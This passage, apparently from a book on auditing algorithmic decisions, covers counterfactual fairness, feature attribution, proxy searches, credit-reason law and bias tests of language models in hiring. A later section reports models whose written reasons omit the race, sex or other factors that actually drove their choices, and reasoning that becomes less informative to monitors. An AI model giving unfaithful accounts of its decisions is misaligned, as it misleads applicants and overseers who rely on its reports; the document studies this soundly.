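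Write q for the chance of admission. Every minority high scorer would also have scored high if white, so counterfactual fairness requires q(minority, high) = q(white, high). By the same reasoning, q(white, low) = q(minority, low). For white high scorers, the rule requires

q(white, high) = ⅓ q(minority, low) + ⅔ q(minority, high),

and substituting the first equation gives q(white, high) = q(minority, low). All four chances are therefore equal, and the college has to hold a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for their own admissions example. Compare the lottery with two other policies:

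| Policy | Minority students | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 50 | 70 |
| All 40 minority high scorers, 11 minority low scorers and 49 white high scorers | 51 | 85.6 |
| High scorers only | 40 | 90 |

The second policy produces more graduates and a slightly more diverse class than the lottery, so anyone who values either goal and does not object to the other should prefer it.

The general theorem assumes that places are limited and that stakeholders agree on how to rank applicants within each group, though they may disagree about how much diversity is worth. For these stakeholders, the best policies set a cut-off in each group and admit everyone above it. Causal rules usually force a college to reject some applicants above the cut-off and admit others below it, and every stakeholder would prefer to swap them. "Almost always" is meant in a technical sense here, and the exceptions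 depend on exact coincidences in how applicants' characteristics are distributed.

A defender of causal rules could answer that the college in the example knows too little about its applicants. If it could work out each applicant's ability from other evidence, as Kusner and colleagues tried to do for law students, it could satisfy counterfactual fairness without a lottery. A defender could also allow race to influence admission through test scores. The college may then admit the 100 high scorers, and no other policy produces more graduates. So the harm a causal rule does depends on how much of race's influence it forbids.

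The most basic answer is that fairness was never meant to be weighed against other goals. Someone who thinks that race must not influence a decision will accept a worse result to prevent it. The theorem shows that results can be worse under that principle, including for the minority applicants it is supposed to protect, but cannot refute the principle itself. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather include diversity among the college's goals and judge policies by their consequences.

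The better policy may also be unlawful. In the example, it admits minority applicants with low scores while rejecting white applicants with high scores, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. An American college that is barred from setting different cut-offs by race cannot choose the policy that does so much better than the lottery.

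## Whether feature attributions show what a model relies on

An insurer has to know which features its model relies on before it can justify or drop them. In a formula with four features, the weights show this. A model with hundreds of inputs and thousands of decision trees is too complex to inspect directly, so auditors usually turn to feature attribution, which divides the output for one person among the inputs. For example, it might attribute $40 of a driver's premium to mileage and $20 to postcode. But two attribution methods can divide the same premium differently.

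### How attribution methods divide a score

The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a person's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the attributions, so they describe the model only for records similar to that person's. SHAP computes Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint profit among partners. SHAP treats the features as the partners, and the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output as the profit.

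Let v(S) be the output to expect if only the features in the set S are known. Add the features one at a time, and record how much the expected output changes as each one joins. The change can depend on the order, so the Shapley value of feature i is its average over all orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over all n! orders, and S contains the features that come before i. With 20 features there are more than two quintillion orders, so in practice software relies on shortcuts or samples.

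A model cannot run with half its inputs missing, so the analyst has to fill the gaps to calculate v(S). The observational version fills them with the values of people who share the known features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The interventional version draws them from the whole population, ignoring any link to the known features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

In both, f is the model, x is this person's record and X is a random person's.

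### Two features that are always equal

Suppose that in an insurer's data every car has both a garage and an alarm or has neither, and that half the cars have both. The model's output is 10 times the garage feature, which is 1 for cars with a garage and 0 for the rest. It never reads the alarm feature. For a driver with both, the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Interventional version | Observational version |
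|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Garage | 10 | 10 |
| Alarm | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

In the interventional column, the garage adds 5 whether it comes first or second and the alarm adds nothing, so their credits are 5 and 0. In the observational column, whichever feature comes first adds 5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 2.5.

A model that reads only the alarm gives every car in the data the same output as the previous model, but the interventional credits reverse to 0 and 5. The observational credits stay at 2.5 each. The interventional credits therefore depend on which of two indistinguishable columns the training algorithm happened to pick, and the observational credits don't show which one it picked.

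Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same example without the factor of 10. They argue that only the interventional version is right, because a feature the model ignores should get no credit. They treat a program's inputs as separate from the facts about a person. The inputs cause the output regardless of how those facts affect each other, so the calculation needs no causal graph of the world. For the same reason, its result does not show what causes what in the world. A large credit for postcode means that the postcode entry affects the premium, but does not mean that living there affects claims.

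Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice depends on the question. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result mostly follows from arithmetic. In a linear model, the interventional value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average,

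φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

which is exactly what resetting the feature removes. Still, an applicant who wants to know which entries hurt the application needs this version.

For research into causes, they prefer the observational version. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a cancer drug, this version ranked more of those 40 near the top, because it spreads credit across correlated genes even when the model has used only some of them. But it also gave credit to body mass index when they had left that feature out of a model that predicted deaths among 25,535 Americans.

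That could help an auditor who suspects a proxy. If the alarm column recorded race and the garage column recorded neighbourhood, race would get 2.5 points of credit even though the model never received it. But sex would also get credit in a model that charged everyone fairly for mileage, because men drive more. Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

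The interventional version has a different weakness. To separate the garage from the alarm, it has to run the model on cars that have only one of them, and no such cars exist. A third model, 20 × garage − 10 × alarm, gives every real car the same output as the first two, but its interventional credits are 10 and −5, so a driver would learn that having an alarm had lowered the score. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also raises the problem of unrealistic records, and proposes splitting the credit into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features.

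*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, in which changing one feature also changes the features it affects. If moving to a village raises a driver's mileage, and therefore their premium, postcode gets credit for the increase even if the model uses only mileage. This version comes closest to what people who judge causal paths want to know, but it requires a causal graph, which is itself open to dispute. Researchers have not settled on one version, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the first two "a source of controversy".

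### What the impossibility theorem proves

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and its average score is 50. An applicant's Shapley values add up to the difference between their score and the average, so an applicant who scores 60 gets a Shapley value of +10 for income. The applicant can't tell from this whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. An applicant who scores exactly 50 gets a value of zero for income, although the model uses nothing else.

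*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalises this problem to every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference from the average. Linear roughly means that if the model only adds up separate effects of each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a line from a reference record to the person's record.

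Take any two ways the output might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising and falling. A user looks only at the attributions and guesses which is true. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where specificity is the user's worst-case chance of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising the second. Tossing a coin does equally well. The proof works because a flexible model can behave in any way near one person and still produce any attribution, by making up the difference far away.

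The theorem requires a feature that varies continuously, reference data that include people outside the neighbourhood in question, and a type of model flexible enough to represent piecewise linear functions. Most neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and the attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might still be more reliable for models trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. They used each attribution method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the model's plain gradient did much better on some tabular datasets,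 but failed on others and on images.

Simpler tests escape the theorem. The slope is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger ones, an auditor can change the feature and run the model again, which tests reliance directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the auditor wants to know whether moving the feature by up to 5% can change the output by 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, n random trials detect such a change with probability

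1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ,

which is 92% after five trials, with no false alarms. For ten features that change together, the auditor needs roughly 20,000 trials. A computer can manage that, but the number grows exponentially, so nobody can check every combination of a hundred features this way.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and suggests crediting groups of features instead of individual ones. The garage and the alarm would then get 5 points as a pair. An auditor who has only records of past decisions cannot justify a more specific claim.

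### Tests of explanation tools

An auditor often does not know in advance what might be wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted false cues in the training images of models that read hand X-rays, read knee X-rays or identify dog breeds. The cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In one case, they added the tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer more than 85% of the time.

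Researchers compared maps of the pixels that four attribution methods credited for a model's output. Identical maps score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. When a model that relied on a tag was given a tagged hand X-ray, its maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against a map of the tag alone. But the maps for models that ignored the tag also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an auditor could easily have concluded that a sound model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed when a model relied on a blurred background.

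An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag might have only untagged images, on which no map can highlight the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail here because the faulty and sound models' maps were too similar, but their scores only partly support this. For hand X-rays, three of the methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own standard. The maps did differ, but no one could have identified the fault from the differences.

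Their experiment with 200 people is more persuasive. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew that the model might rely on a false cue. The median ratings for faulty models were:

| Explanation shown | Participants without a warning | Participants with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Pixel attributions | 3 | 3 |
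| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had been warned and were shown the importance of named concepts rejected the faulty model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds by measuring success differently, and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP or LIME, and an insurer's table is easier to audit than an image because every input has a name. But an auditor who sees a large attribution for years at the same address has no reason to worry unless they already suspect that this feature stands in for something else.

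The most relevant test for lenders is Blattner, Stark and colleagues' *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a study by the non-profit FinRegLab with researchers at Stanford. Seven technology companies applied their explanation tools to the same four credit models, and the researchers also applied open-source tools. These models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features. Four of the companies also supplied their own models. The data came from a representative sample of American credit files from 2009 to 2017.

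The researchers asked whether each tool identified features that were related to a model's predictions, whether different tools identified the same features, and whether the results were useful to lenders and applicants. They applied these criteria to three legal tasks: giving reasons for a refusal, investigating disparate impact, and managing the risk that a model will fail when conditions change. Some tools found relevant information for every task, but no tool was best at all of them.

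This is more encouraging than Bilodeau and colleagues' results, partly because the questions differ. A tool can identify the features that matter most to a refusal without predicting how the score would respond to a small change in one of them. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide some feature descriptions from the companies. A tool can therefore identify an important feature even when its users do not know exactly what the feature records or why it predicts default.

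Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, use attributions to check whether a model relies on different features for similar people in different groups. For example, it might approve a man because of his credit score and a similar woman because of her job history. They match each person with the most financially similar member of the other group who had the same recorded outcome, then compare the pair's attributions. On simulated data and three real datasets, including one of American mortgages, models that met standard tests of equal outcomes still had large differences in attributions. Training the models to reduce these differences lowered accuracy only slightly.

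The comparison depends heavily on the reference point. Popoola and Sheppard describe an applicant who earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and a match who earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. Measured from each group's own average, the applicant is $10,000 above and the match is $7,000 above, so the match gets less credit for income despite earning more. Measured from $50,000, they are $10,000 and $12,000 above. Popoola and Sheppard sensibly use one reference point for each pair, but that doesn't make every remaining difference unfair. If a model never receives the protected attribute, two people with identical inputs always get identical credits, so any difference between matched applicants must come from inputs on which they differ. Somebody still has to judge whether those inputs are legitimate.

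Attributions are also weak evidence when a company has something to hide, because researchers have shown that explanations can be manipulated.

### Searching for proxies inside a model

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, search for proxies directly. They treat a model as a program and examine each component of it, such as one question in a decision tree. A component counts as a proxy in use if it is both strongly associated with the protected attribute and influential in the decision. Let C be the component's result and A the protected attribute. The association is

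1 − [H(C | A) + H(A | C)] / H(C, A),

where H measures uncertainty. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The influence is the probability that the decision changes when the component's result for one person replaces its result for another.

In one of their examples, a bank hides its discrimination by approving people from white neighbourhoods who want a loan and people from black neighbourhoods who don't. If half of each group wants a loan, the bank approves 50% of both and passes a simple comparison of outcomes. The component that checks the neighbourhood has an association of 1 with race. If the groups are the same size, it also has an influence of 0.5, because the replacement value comes from the other group half the time and reverses the decision.

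The association must run in both directions, or the search would flag every use of an address. If a bank prefers a set of suburbs that are racially mixed overall, the component that checks for those suburbs does not reveal an applicant's race, even though the full address may.

Datta and colleagues tried the method on about 48,000 American census records, using predicted income as a stand-in for a loan decision. They deleted gender from the data and trained a decision tree. The search flagged the tree's first question, about relationship status, because the possible answers included "husband" and "wife". The researchers then simplified part of the tree to bring the proxy's influence below their threshold.

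In a smaller example, with 125 Japanese credit applicants, the whole model had an association with gender of only 0.005, while its first question, about joblessness, had one of 0.020. Both are low compared with the earlier insurance example, in which three-quarters of men and one-quarter of women drive high mileages and the association between mileage and sex is about 0.10. Datta and colleagues add that a lender might defend joblessness as a business necessity, so the search only finds candidates for a person to judge.

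The search also cannot separate the legitimate part of a component's weight from the illegitimate part. In the insurance example, a strict enough search would flag mileage but would not find the $50 overcharge.

To search a model for proxies, the auditor needs its internal workings, a record of people's protected attributes, and a company that is not trying to evade the search. The search can miss many weak proxies spread across a model even if their combined influence is large, and Datta and colleagues did not extend the method to deep neural networks. They prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once. The verdict can therefore depend on how the program is written, and two programs that always make the same decisions may get different verdicts.

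*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a test that needs only the ability to run the model. The auditor lists the protected attributes and their close proxies, sets them to the values of the advantaged group, and scores the applicant again. If the decision changes, the auditor sends it to a person for review.

Barach tested this on a logistic regression trained on the same kind of census records, treating a high income as a successful application. Re-scoring changed 8% of decisions, and 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances. Reviewing the 5% of decisions whose scores changed most found 55% of those wrongly rejected applicants, while choosing cases by group membership found 6%. The comparison is partly circular, because re-scoring also defined who had been wrongly rejected. The model was also an easy test case, because it received sex,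 race and an indicator of age directly.

Barach also ranked decisions by the share of attribution that went to protected features. This ranking placed a changed decision above an unchanged one with a probability of only 0.265, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Protected features can account for much of a score that is far from the threshold, while a small contribution can reverse a borderline decision.

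In Barach's worked example, an applicant's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after re-scoring. The itemised explanation attributed 9.83 points of the increase to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race, a total of about 21.5. The explanation came from a linear approximation, which left more than two-fifths of the roughly 38-point increase unexplained.

Correcting every flagged decision raised women's acceptance rate from 8% to 45% of men's, still far below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Education and working hours, which Barach had classed as merit, accounted for much of the remaining gap. The test measures only the proxies the auditor lists, and Barach describes it as "model based, not causal".

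### Reasons the law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit, even when the lenders use complex models. Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said in The Financial Brand's *Banks* that there was "no special exemption for artificial intelligence". The bureau also warned lenders not to tick a standard reason on a form if it misrepresented the real one.

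The official commentary on the Act's Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car was a reason, the lender must disclose it, even when the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

The commentary lets lenders choose reasons by comparing an applicant's points on each factor with an average. They may use the average of all applicants or of those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for length of credit history:

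| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 20 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 22 |
| Average of those who just passed | 24 | 23 |

The largest shortfall is 10 points for income when the comparison is with all applicants, but 8 points for credit history when it is with those who just passed, so a lender could truthfully give either as the main reason. For a scorecard that simply adds up points, the comparison with all applicants gives the same result as interventional Shapley values.

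In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, after a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, which covers both hiring and credit scoring.

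Both legal systems require an explanation of how the decision was made, so an accurate account of the model can satisfy them even if nobody knows why a feature predicts the outcome. The lender that gave points for a certificate in personal finance could truthfully tell an applicant that it had refused her because she didn't have one, even though getting the certificate would not make her more likely to repay.

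## Whether decisions by language and image models can be checked

The lender that gave points for a certificate could at least name the entry that counted against an applicant. A language model that screens job applications receives each CV as running text, and a model that reads X-rays receives a grid of pixels. Nobody can give a causal account of a single word or pixel. The closest thing to a feature in such a model is a concept it represents internally, such as an applicant's experience or sex. The model represents the concept as a pattern in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output.

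The company did not choose the concepts its language or image model relies on and has no list of them, so somebody has to find them before anyone can justify them. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) offers a way to detect an image model that recognises cows by the grass behind them. The method divides a photograph into patches, finds those that look most like grassland and those that matter most to the answer "cow", and measures how much the two sets overlap. A large overlap suggests that the model relies on the grass but does not prove it, because a patch that looks like grassland may also contain the cow's legs.

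A model can also represent a concept that has no effect on its output. Medical imaging is the best-known case in which people have to distinguish the concepts a model represents from those that affect its output.

### Race in medical images

Radiologists cannot normally tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained neural networks to predict the race that American patients had reported. As in Gillis's mortgage study, an accuracy of 0.5 is guesswork:

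| Basis for predicting that a patient is black | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from hospitals the network had not seen | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Mammograms | 0.82 to 0.84 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diseases | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Activations of a network trained to detect disease | 0.86 |

Body build, breast density and disease therefore explain little of the networks' success, and nobody can explain well what they detect. The last row is the most relevant to diagnosis. The researchers trained a network to find disease in chest X-rays, removed its final layer and froze the rest. They then used a method called probing, training a new final layer to predict race from the same activations.

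A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about race, but the original final layer may ignore it. Let h be the activations, w the weights that turn them into a diagnosis, and r the direction in which the probe finds race. Moving the activations a distance t along r changes the diagnostic score from w·h to

w·(h + tr) = w·h + t(w·r).

If w·r = 0, the score stays the same however accurately the probe predicts race. Banerjee and colleagues accept that the ability to predict race is not itself the problem, but they worry that if a model used race to misdiagnose black patients, a radiologist looking at the same scans could not tell.

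Ben Glocker and colleagues made the same distinction in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), and concluded that retraining a final layer cannot establish whether a model uses race. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that diagnostic models do take demographic shortcuts, and that corrections which closed the gaps between groups at one hospital often failed elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer in new settings. A probe is therefore a sensible way to decide which models to investigate, but it cannot prove that a model relies on demographic information.

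### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

With text, an auditor can test reliance more directly by changing the name on a CV. Early experiments of this kind suggested that telling a language model not to discriminate was enough to prevent bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the instruction still works when the prompt is more like real hiring.

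The researchers made versions of 111 IT workers' CVs that differed only in names and pronouns, which signalled a black or white man or woman. In each prompt, they told the model to act as a candidate screening agent, described the job, gave the CV and asked whether to interview the person. They also included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another ruled out discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups as well as against them.

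In short prompts, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then named an employer, such as Meta, gave the job's location and pasted in a description of company culture from the employer's careers page. With the same instructions, the gap between black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, an open model. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no immediately. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and some combinations of model, instruction and context produced gaps of up to 15 points.

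All these gaps favoured black candidates over white ones, and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity on Meta's page caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after those passages were deleted. A description of Palantir, for a job in Texas, had a similar effect. Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning removed the gap in the Meta prompts, but it returned when the researchers added to the prompt that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview.

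Removing names was not enough either. When the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs, the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory.

The prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions, and the candidates all worked in IT. But the result is a problem for any employer that has tested a model with one prompt and used it with another, because a language model's reliance on a name can depend on whether the prompt includes a paragraph about company values. An insurer's pricing formula, by contrast, relies on the same features however the insurer describes its policies.

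### Newer models and other tasks

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names over black-sounding ones by 2.12 points. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured black-sounding names, by at most 3.01 points. The pattern for sex was similar, and one model favoured women by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap for race or sex.

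This is encouraging, but the prompts resembled the simpler ones in the earlier experiment. They named the firm but did not describe its culture or limit the number of interviews. They also required one-word answers. We therefore can't tell from this study whether realistic context still brings the bias back in newer models.

The direction of a gap also depends on what the employer asks the software to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in twelve versions. Every model gave the men's versions higher estimates, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Part of this gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the men's versions and "empathetic" in the women's. With identical wording in a smaller sample, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as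 ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. An employer's software could therefore invite more women to interview but suggest paying them less.

Comparing averages would miss some effects of a candidate's name. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly a million CV summaries written by four models. Changing the name hardly affected the facts in a summary but subtly changed the evaluative language, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, these changes in language made decisions less stable without consistently helping one group.

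In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to apply the path-based approach to such models. They generated 60,884 CVs that match American population statistics, then split the effect of sex or race on a model's score into three parts. One runs through education and experience, another through name and address, and the third is direct. In 6 of 120 tests, direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled, so a comparison of total effects would have missed both.

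The researchers also report a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests where the CV did not state the person's sex or race. This is hard to accept as described, because they wrote the CVs by rules that used only education, experience, age, name and state. Sex could affect the score only through those items, so its direct effect should be zero. First names nearly reveal sex, and the researchers merged some detailed categories before estimating the effects, so they may have counted part of the influence of names as a direct effect. The models probably did respond to sex, but that response may have come through names.

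### Whether stated reasons can serve as the justification

Unlike a pricing formula, a language model can write out reasons for its decision. If those reasons were complete, an employer could use them to identify every feature the model relied on and check each one.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that the reasons models gave for their answers could be badly incomplete. They gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

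Karvonen and Marks found the same omission in hiring. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs changed with the candidate's race or sex, but none of its explanations acknowledged either. One of these CVs described about 20 years of IT work in the military. The model judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, but cited the military background as a reason for rejection when he was named Todd Baker. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations would have found nothing wrong with it.

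In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for factors that affect a model's decisions but are missing from its written reasoning. One language model reads a sample of applications and proposes attributes that might matter. Another writes two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. The researchers then count how often the tested model's decision changes in each direction. They report an attribute as an unstated factor if it shifts decisions significantly and the written reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

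One study tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. In one loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision differed between the two versions of an application. In one such pair, it called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one version and an acceptable weakness in the other.

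Few auditors would have thought to test some of these factors. Two Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than informal ones. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points for a software job that did not mention languages. Formal writing might be a sign of care with money, or only of schooling, so people who want a causal account would ask a lender to explain the correlation. The lender could not do so if it took its reasons from the model's own text.

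The search cannot find an attribute that nobody proposes, although it detected 85% of the hidden biases that the researchers planted to test it. It also counts a denial as a mention. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, in one loan case as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background had changed the decision anyway, the search would have classed it as a stated factor.

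The omissions are also a legal risk for American lenders, which must give applicants the true reasons for a refusal. The problem may get worse. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons don't concern hiring, but they weaken the case for relying on written reasons.

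### Changing a concept inside the model

If neither instructions nor stated reasons are dependable, an auditor can try to change the model's internal representation of a concept. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex in four open models. They began with short invented scenarios, unrelated to the CVs, that differed only in the person's race or sex. At each layer of the network, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then rescaled each component of the result by how much it normally varies and scaled the whole to length 1, which gave a direction u for each attribute.

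They then calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a CV, they replaced every activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

and made the same correction for the other attribute. Suppose prompts about white people average 6 along the race direction and prompts about black people average 2. The midpoint is 4, so the edit moves an activation at 7 to 4, and one at 1 to 4 as well. It leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged.

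The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them, even with the realistic prompts. It also reduced the gap between colleges, although the researchers had found the race direction without using any colleges. This suggests that the models had been responding to the race they inferred, not just to the colleges' prestige. The direction may still include things associated with names, such as social class.

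The edit had costs, which varied between models:

| Model | Score on a general-knowledge test, before and after | Share of candidates accepted in realistic prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias. For Gemma-3 12B, that explanation seems insufficient. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the lower group would add 6 points to the average, and closing an equal gap between men and women could add another 6. Acceptance rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably changed something besides the influence of race and sex.

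An auditor can also swap activations between two inputs. The auditor runs the model on Todd Baker's CV and on Tamika Williams's, and stores the activations from both. The auditor then runs Todd's CV again, but replaces the activations at one point in the network with Tamika's. If the answer changes from no to yes, the activations at that point carried a difference between the CVs that affected the answer. A swap can therefore provide evidence that the model relies on a feature, which a probe cannot.

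SHIFT, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), is the method that comes closest to justifying every feature. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to use gender. A second network then split the classifier's activations into many smaller components, few of them active at once, and the researchers calculated which components most affected the classifier's output. A person read the passages that activated each of these and deleted the components related to gender. After some retraining, the classifier did nearly as well on a balanced set of biographies as one trained on balanced data.

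SHIFT needs no balanced data, which makes it attractive to a company whose records are all skewed in the same way. But the reviewer judges relevance by reading examples, so Selbst and Barocas's objection to relying on intuition also applies. It would also be harder to judge the relevance of a component that responds to gaps in employment than it was to decide that gender is irrelevant to being a professor.

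### Incomplete removal and rival explanations

An edit can reduce a measured gap without removing the concept. The formula above changes activations along one direction per attribute, and information about race can survive in other directions. Because of the rescaling, the edit does not in general make the two groups' average activations equal, so a new probe might still tell the groups apart. Karvonen and Marks say they aim to prevent race and sex from influencing the decision, and they don't claim to have erased every trace of either. They also cite a less successful attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, who used a more elaborate search to find representations of race in two small models. Removing those representations cut the bias by only about half, and the correction transferred poorly to prompts with different wording.

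Several causal accounts can fit the same network. Suppose a model scores applicants by their experience, e, and has an internal signal g that is 1 for women and 0 for men. One unit computes e + g, another computes e − g, and the output is their average, which is always e. A man and a woman who both have e = 5 get the same score. If an auditor puts the man's value for the first unit into the woman's run, the two units hold 5 and 4, and her score falls to 4.5. This swap suggests that the model relies on sex, although changing an applicant's sex never changes the score. The auditor could describe the model as ignoring sex, or as rewarding women in one unit and penalising them equally in the other.

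In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for such ambiguity in networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They found several sub-networks that reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms that passed the usual causal tests. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm if the analyst may use any function, however complicated, to translate between activations and concepts. They also obtained a perfect match for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

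Internal tests still have some value despite this result, because analysts normally use only simple translations, such as a single direction. But that restriction assumes something about how the network stores concepts, much as a causal graph assumes something about the world. Passing an internal test shows that a company's account is consistent with the model. A regulator should still check whether the account predicts what happens to new applications when someone changes the name, the college or the prompt.

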